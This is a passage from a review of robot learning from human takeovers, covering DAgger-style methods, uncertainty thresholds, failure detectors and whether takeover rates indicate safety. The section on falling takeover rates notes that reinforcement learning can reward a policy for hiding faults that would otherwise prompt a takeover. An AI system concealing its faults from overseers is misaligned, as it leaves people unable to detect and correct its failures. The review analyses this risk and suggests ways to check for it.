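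Each of two rounds on the box task used 600 unassisted runs and 360 runs with takeovers, for 1,920 runs in total. The final policy folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. There was no version of the policy without takeovers, so their contribution is unknown.

Two laundry experiments used no human takeovers. In the first, the robot folded T-shirts and shorts, with 300 unassisted runs per round. Its success rate passed 90% after one round, and it folded 50% more items per hour after two. In the second, the robot often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 unassisted runs fixed this and brought the success rate to 97%. A policy that already completes a task fairly often can therefore become more reliable through practice and reward alone. Amin and colleagues expect takeovers to fix large mistakes but not subtle ones such as slowness,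 partly because a takeover disrupts the robot's behaviour and even experts correct inconsistently.

In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy to pick shirts, skirts, trousers and towels out of a basket and fold them. It learned from 37 hours of folding data, which included takeovers. In 80 test runs, 20 for each kind of item, it succeeded 74 times. An older model, π0, succeeded 61 times after training on folding data. The two models also differed in design and earlier training, so the 13 extra successes can't be attributed specifically to the takeovers.

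The earlier training clearly mattered. Su and colleagues trained three versions on the same shirt-folding data after different amounts of general robot data:

| General robot data | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|
| 500 hours | 11 of 20 |
| 2,500 hours | 14 of 20 |
| 5,000 hours | 20 of 20 |

*Learning While Deploying* (2026) reports the strongest recent field result. A fleet of 16 two-armed robots worked on eight real tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. A single policy was trained by reinforcement learning on takeovers and unassisted runs from the whole fleet. Its average success rate reached 95%, with the largest gains on the longest tasks. This is good evidence for combining takeovers with reinforcement learning on unassisted runs, but not for takeovers alone. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by contrast, 96 robots learn from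 their own runs without new demonstrations or corrective actions. Training one fleet with takeovers and a similar one without them would measure what takeovers add.

### When imitating corrections isn't enough

Takeovers can teach a policy to rely on irrelevant cues. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), a policy for folding cardboard boxes scored 24% after training on demonstrations, apparently measured as average progress through the task. Operators then collected takeovers in rounds that each produced 1 to 1.5 hours of data. Training on the takeovers alone made the policy worse, partly because the demonstrations had been recorded with the robot in a cage and the policy could use the missing cage as a cue. A mixture of takeovers and whole runs worked better than either alone, and the researchers consider the takeovers crucial to good performance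 on this task.

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, compared learning by imitation with learning from reward, using the same human corrections. Their humanoid robot had a fixed policy for each of three precise tasks. In 8 to 10 runs per task, an operator added small adjustments to the robot's movements without taking over completely. One version learned to imitate these adjustments. The other used them only to decide when and in which directions to adjust the movements, then learned the adjustments themselves from reward in two rounds of unassisted runs.

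| Task | Original policy | Imitating corrections | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Putting a marker in a groove | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Stacking cups | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Total | 12 of 36 | 11 of 36 | 27 of 36 |

Imitating the corrections therefore brought no overall improvement, while learning from reward more than doubled the success rate. The reward version had more data and a narrower choice of movements, which may explain part of the difference. To check this, Singh and colleagues restricted the imitation version to the same directions of movement. On the same recorded states, its typical adjustment was still 3.7 times as large as the reward version's, but they didn't report how often this restricted version succeeded.

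Success rates can also hide clumsy behaviour, such as the needless recovery movements that *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* counted in successful runs.

### HG-DAgger's measure of doubt

The second question is whether takeovers can help people know when a policy will fail. HG-DAgger tries to answer it with a measure of doubt. As in EnsembleDAgger, this is the disagreement among several networks, each of which proposes a steering angle and a speed. The computer combines the variances of the two:

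doubt = √(steering variance² + speed variance²)

If the variances are 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is 0.05. Doubt should be high in situations that the training data cover poorly, because training has done little to make the networks' outputs agree there.

The computer records the doubt each time the operator takes over, and the threshold for too much doubt is the average of the last quarter of these values. After 40 takeovers, it would be the average of the last ten. Kelly and colleagues use only the last quarter because the policies running during those takeovers most resemble the final one.

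The threshold was tested in simulation by starting the trained policy in states on either side of it. All the starting states came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds.

| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

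Collisions were 12 times rarer and road departures 20 times rarer when the car started with doubt below the threshold, so doubt helps predict risk. But starting below the threshold doesn't make the car safe, because it still collided about once every 1.6 km.

Kelly and colleagues mapped the doubt of the policy trained on the real car over 40 random arrangements of simulated parked cars. The learned threshold was close to the best value for separating open road from parked cars and off-road areas. A slightly higher threshold marked some dangerous areas as safe, and a slightly lower one marked safe areas as dangerous.

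None of these tests used doubt as an alarm during a drive, and the threshold may be too high for that use. It is an average of doubt values recorded at takeovers, so some of those takeovers, perhaps about half, happened at lower doubt. An alarm with this threshold would not have sounded when the operator took over in those cases. The values were also recorded after the operator had reacted. If doubt was rising as the car got into trouble, it was lower when the mistake began, so the alarm might not give an early warning.

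Disagreement between networks can also cause false alarms. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2023), alarms based on this disagreement often went off when an arm was about to grasp or release an object, a moment when several actions may be reasonable.

### Detectors trained on the moments before a takeover

A detector can learn from what the robot was doing when operators stepped in, rather than measure the policy's uncertainty. The 2023 system by Liu and colleagues treats the states just before a takeover as failures, so the robot doesn't have to drop or break anything to provide examples. The system predicts the next ten steps and calls the operator if they look like those failures or are unlike anything in the demonstrations.

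To test the detector, an operator watched complete runs and took over as they saw fit. The researchers then measured

overlap = steps marked by both / steps marked by either

The overlap between the steps marked by the detector and those marked by the operator was 0.21 to 0.32 on four tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.20 for three older methods. If the operator and the detector each mark 100 steps and agree on 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. This measure is somewhat harsh, since a useful warning given before the operator would have acted also lowers the score.

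The alarm was more useful in practice than the overlap suggests. By the third round, the robot and operator together succeeded 83–100% of the time, compared with 58–88% with ThriftyDAgger deciding when to call the operator. The number of takeovers was about the same. Only one person operated the robot on each task, so the detector may have learned that person's habits.

Singh and colleagues trained one detector on states during the operator's corrections and another on the five states before each correction. They then ran the original policy ten times without an operator. The second detector went off in all ten runs. The first never went off, because states during a correction show the effects of the operator's help, which are absent when the robot works alone.

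However, going off in every run doesn't show that a detector can predict failure, since one that always goes off would do the same. On held-out recordings of the marker task, the second detector caught only 17 of the 36 moments when a correction began. It distinguished states before a correction from other states much better than chance, but these made up only 3.7% of all states, and its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) averaged roughly 14% across possible settings.

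Singh and colleagues use the detector only to switch on small adjustments, so a false alarm may do little harm. A detector that alerts people would need to be much more accurate. The researchers also point out that their detector depends on when a particular operator steps in, so a different operator might produce a different detector.

### When takeovers become rare

Many teams treat a falling takeover rate as a sign of progress. In the Sirius experiments, the operator's share of the steps fell from round to round, and on one simulated task the takeovers also became less frequent and shorter. Su and colleagues call the rate a practical signal of whether to collect more corrections. That use is sensible because few new corrections means little new training data, but using the rate to decide whether a robot is safe is riskier.

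The takeover rate depends on the operator as well as the robot:

takeovers per hour = faults per hour × share the operator acts on + needless takeovers per hour

Suppose a robot makes 20 faults an hour. The operator acts on 90% of them and also takes over twice when nothing is wrong, which makes 20 takeovers an hour. The rate could then fall to 11 for very different reasons:

| What changed | Takeovers per hour | Faults missed per hour |
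|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 2 |
| The policy makes half as many faults | 11 | 1 |
| The operator tires and acts on only 45% of faults | 11 | 11 |
| The operator trusts the robot, acts on 55% and never takes over needlessly | 11 | 9 |
| Half the faults become impossible for the operator to see | 11 | 11 |

Only the first change makes the robot safer. The others are plausible because people become less vigilant as faults become rare, and because reinforcement learning can reward a policy for hiding faults that would otherwise prompt a takeover. A team could tell these cases apart by deliberately making the robot go wrong in a safe setting and counting how often the operator reacts.

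The takeover rate also depends on the procedure. Yu and colleagues found that it fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds with ARMADA, compared with 8.8 points with Sirius. But ARMADA started with a higher rate because its rewinding gives the operator more to do, so the size of the fall doesn't show which policy needed less intervention at the end.

Sirius-Fleet also uses the takeover rate to adjust its own alarm. When operators take over less often on a task, the alarm becomes less sensitive to unfamiliar situations, on the assumption that the policy has improved. If that assumption is right, there are fewer needless alarms. But after the first round, operators watch only when the alarm goes off, so missed failures also lower the takeover rate and make the alarm even less sensitive. Liu and colleagues don't report that this happened, and the success rate of over 95% with human help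 suggests that it wasn't a serious problem in their tests. The success rate is an important check because, unlike the takeover rate, it falls when the system misses a failure.

As takeovers become rarer, the policy may also learn less from them about recovering from errors. In the ordinary takeovers that Hu and colleagues examined, operators in early rounds spent one step backing the robot out for every three steps continuing the task. In later rounds, they spent only one step backing out for every ten continuing the task.

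### What the recordings tell an overseer

Somebody deciding whether to let a robot work alone could examine the data left over from its training. DAgger, DART and takeovers leave different kinds of evidence:

| Data | What it shows about the policy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger labels | How its actions differ from the expert's in the states it reached | Whether a difference was dangerous |
| DART demonstrations | How its actions differ from the operator's in the states the operator reached | What happens when the policy is in control |
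| Takeovers | When an operator thought it needed help, and what they did about it | Faults the operator missed |

Only takeovers record a person's judgement that the robot's behaviour had become unacceptable. An overseer can review what happened just before each takeover and check whether the same problem recurs. DAgger's labels cover every step, so they can show where the policy started to go wrong if people labelled those steps accurately.

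This use of takeovers requires recordings of the robot's own steps, which HG-DAgger leaves out of its training data. Sirius keeps them, but its best way of saving storage is to delete the runs with the fewest takeovers. That makes sense for training, but it removes the runs most likely to contain faults that nobody noticed, which an overseer would need to see.

Even a complete recording of a takeover doesn't show why it happened. If an operator moves an arm away from a full glass, the problem could have been the glass, the arm's speed or its route. *OopsieRecover* (2026) describes a system that adds a comment in words to each takeover. A vision-language model then suggests several explanations, and the system looks for ones that fit all the recorded takeovers without being too narrow or too broad. This may help an overseer understand a recurring fault, although an explanation that fits the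 takeovers can still be wrong.

Data from human takeover, DAgger, and DART do not measure how often the final policy will fail on its own. DAgger runs and takeovers involve earlier versions of the policy, and after a takeover no one can tell whether the robot would have recovered unaided. The data also provide little information about how the policy will behave in places the robot has never been, and a fault that every operator overlooks can remain uncorrected in the final policy.

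Measuring the failure rate requires testing the policy without human help, and most tests so far are too small to find rare faults. A fault that occurs once in 100 runs has a 72% chance of not appearing in 32 runs, the number used for Sirius. By the rule of three, DeMaVLA's 20 successes in 20 attempts at folding towels are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 15%.

A team needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. At DeMaVLA's average of 2 minutes 18 seconds per run, this would take one robot 115 hours, or 16 robots just over seven hours, not counting resets. The result would apply only to conditions like those in the test, and the team would have to repeat the test whenever new corrections changed the policy.
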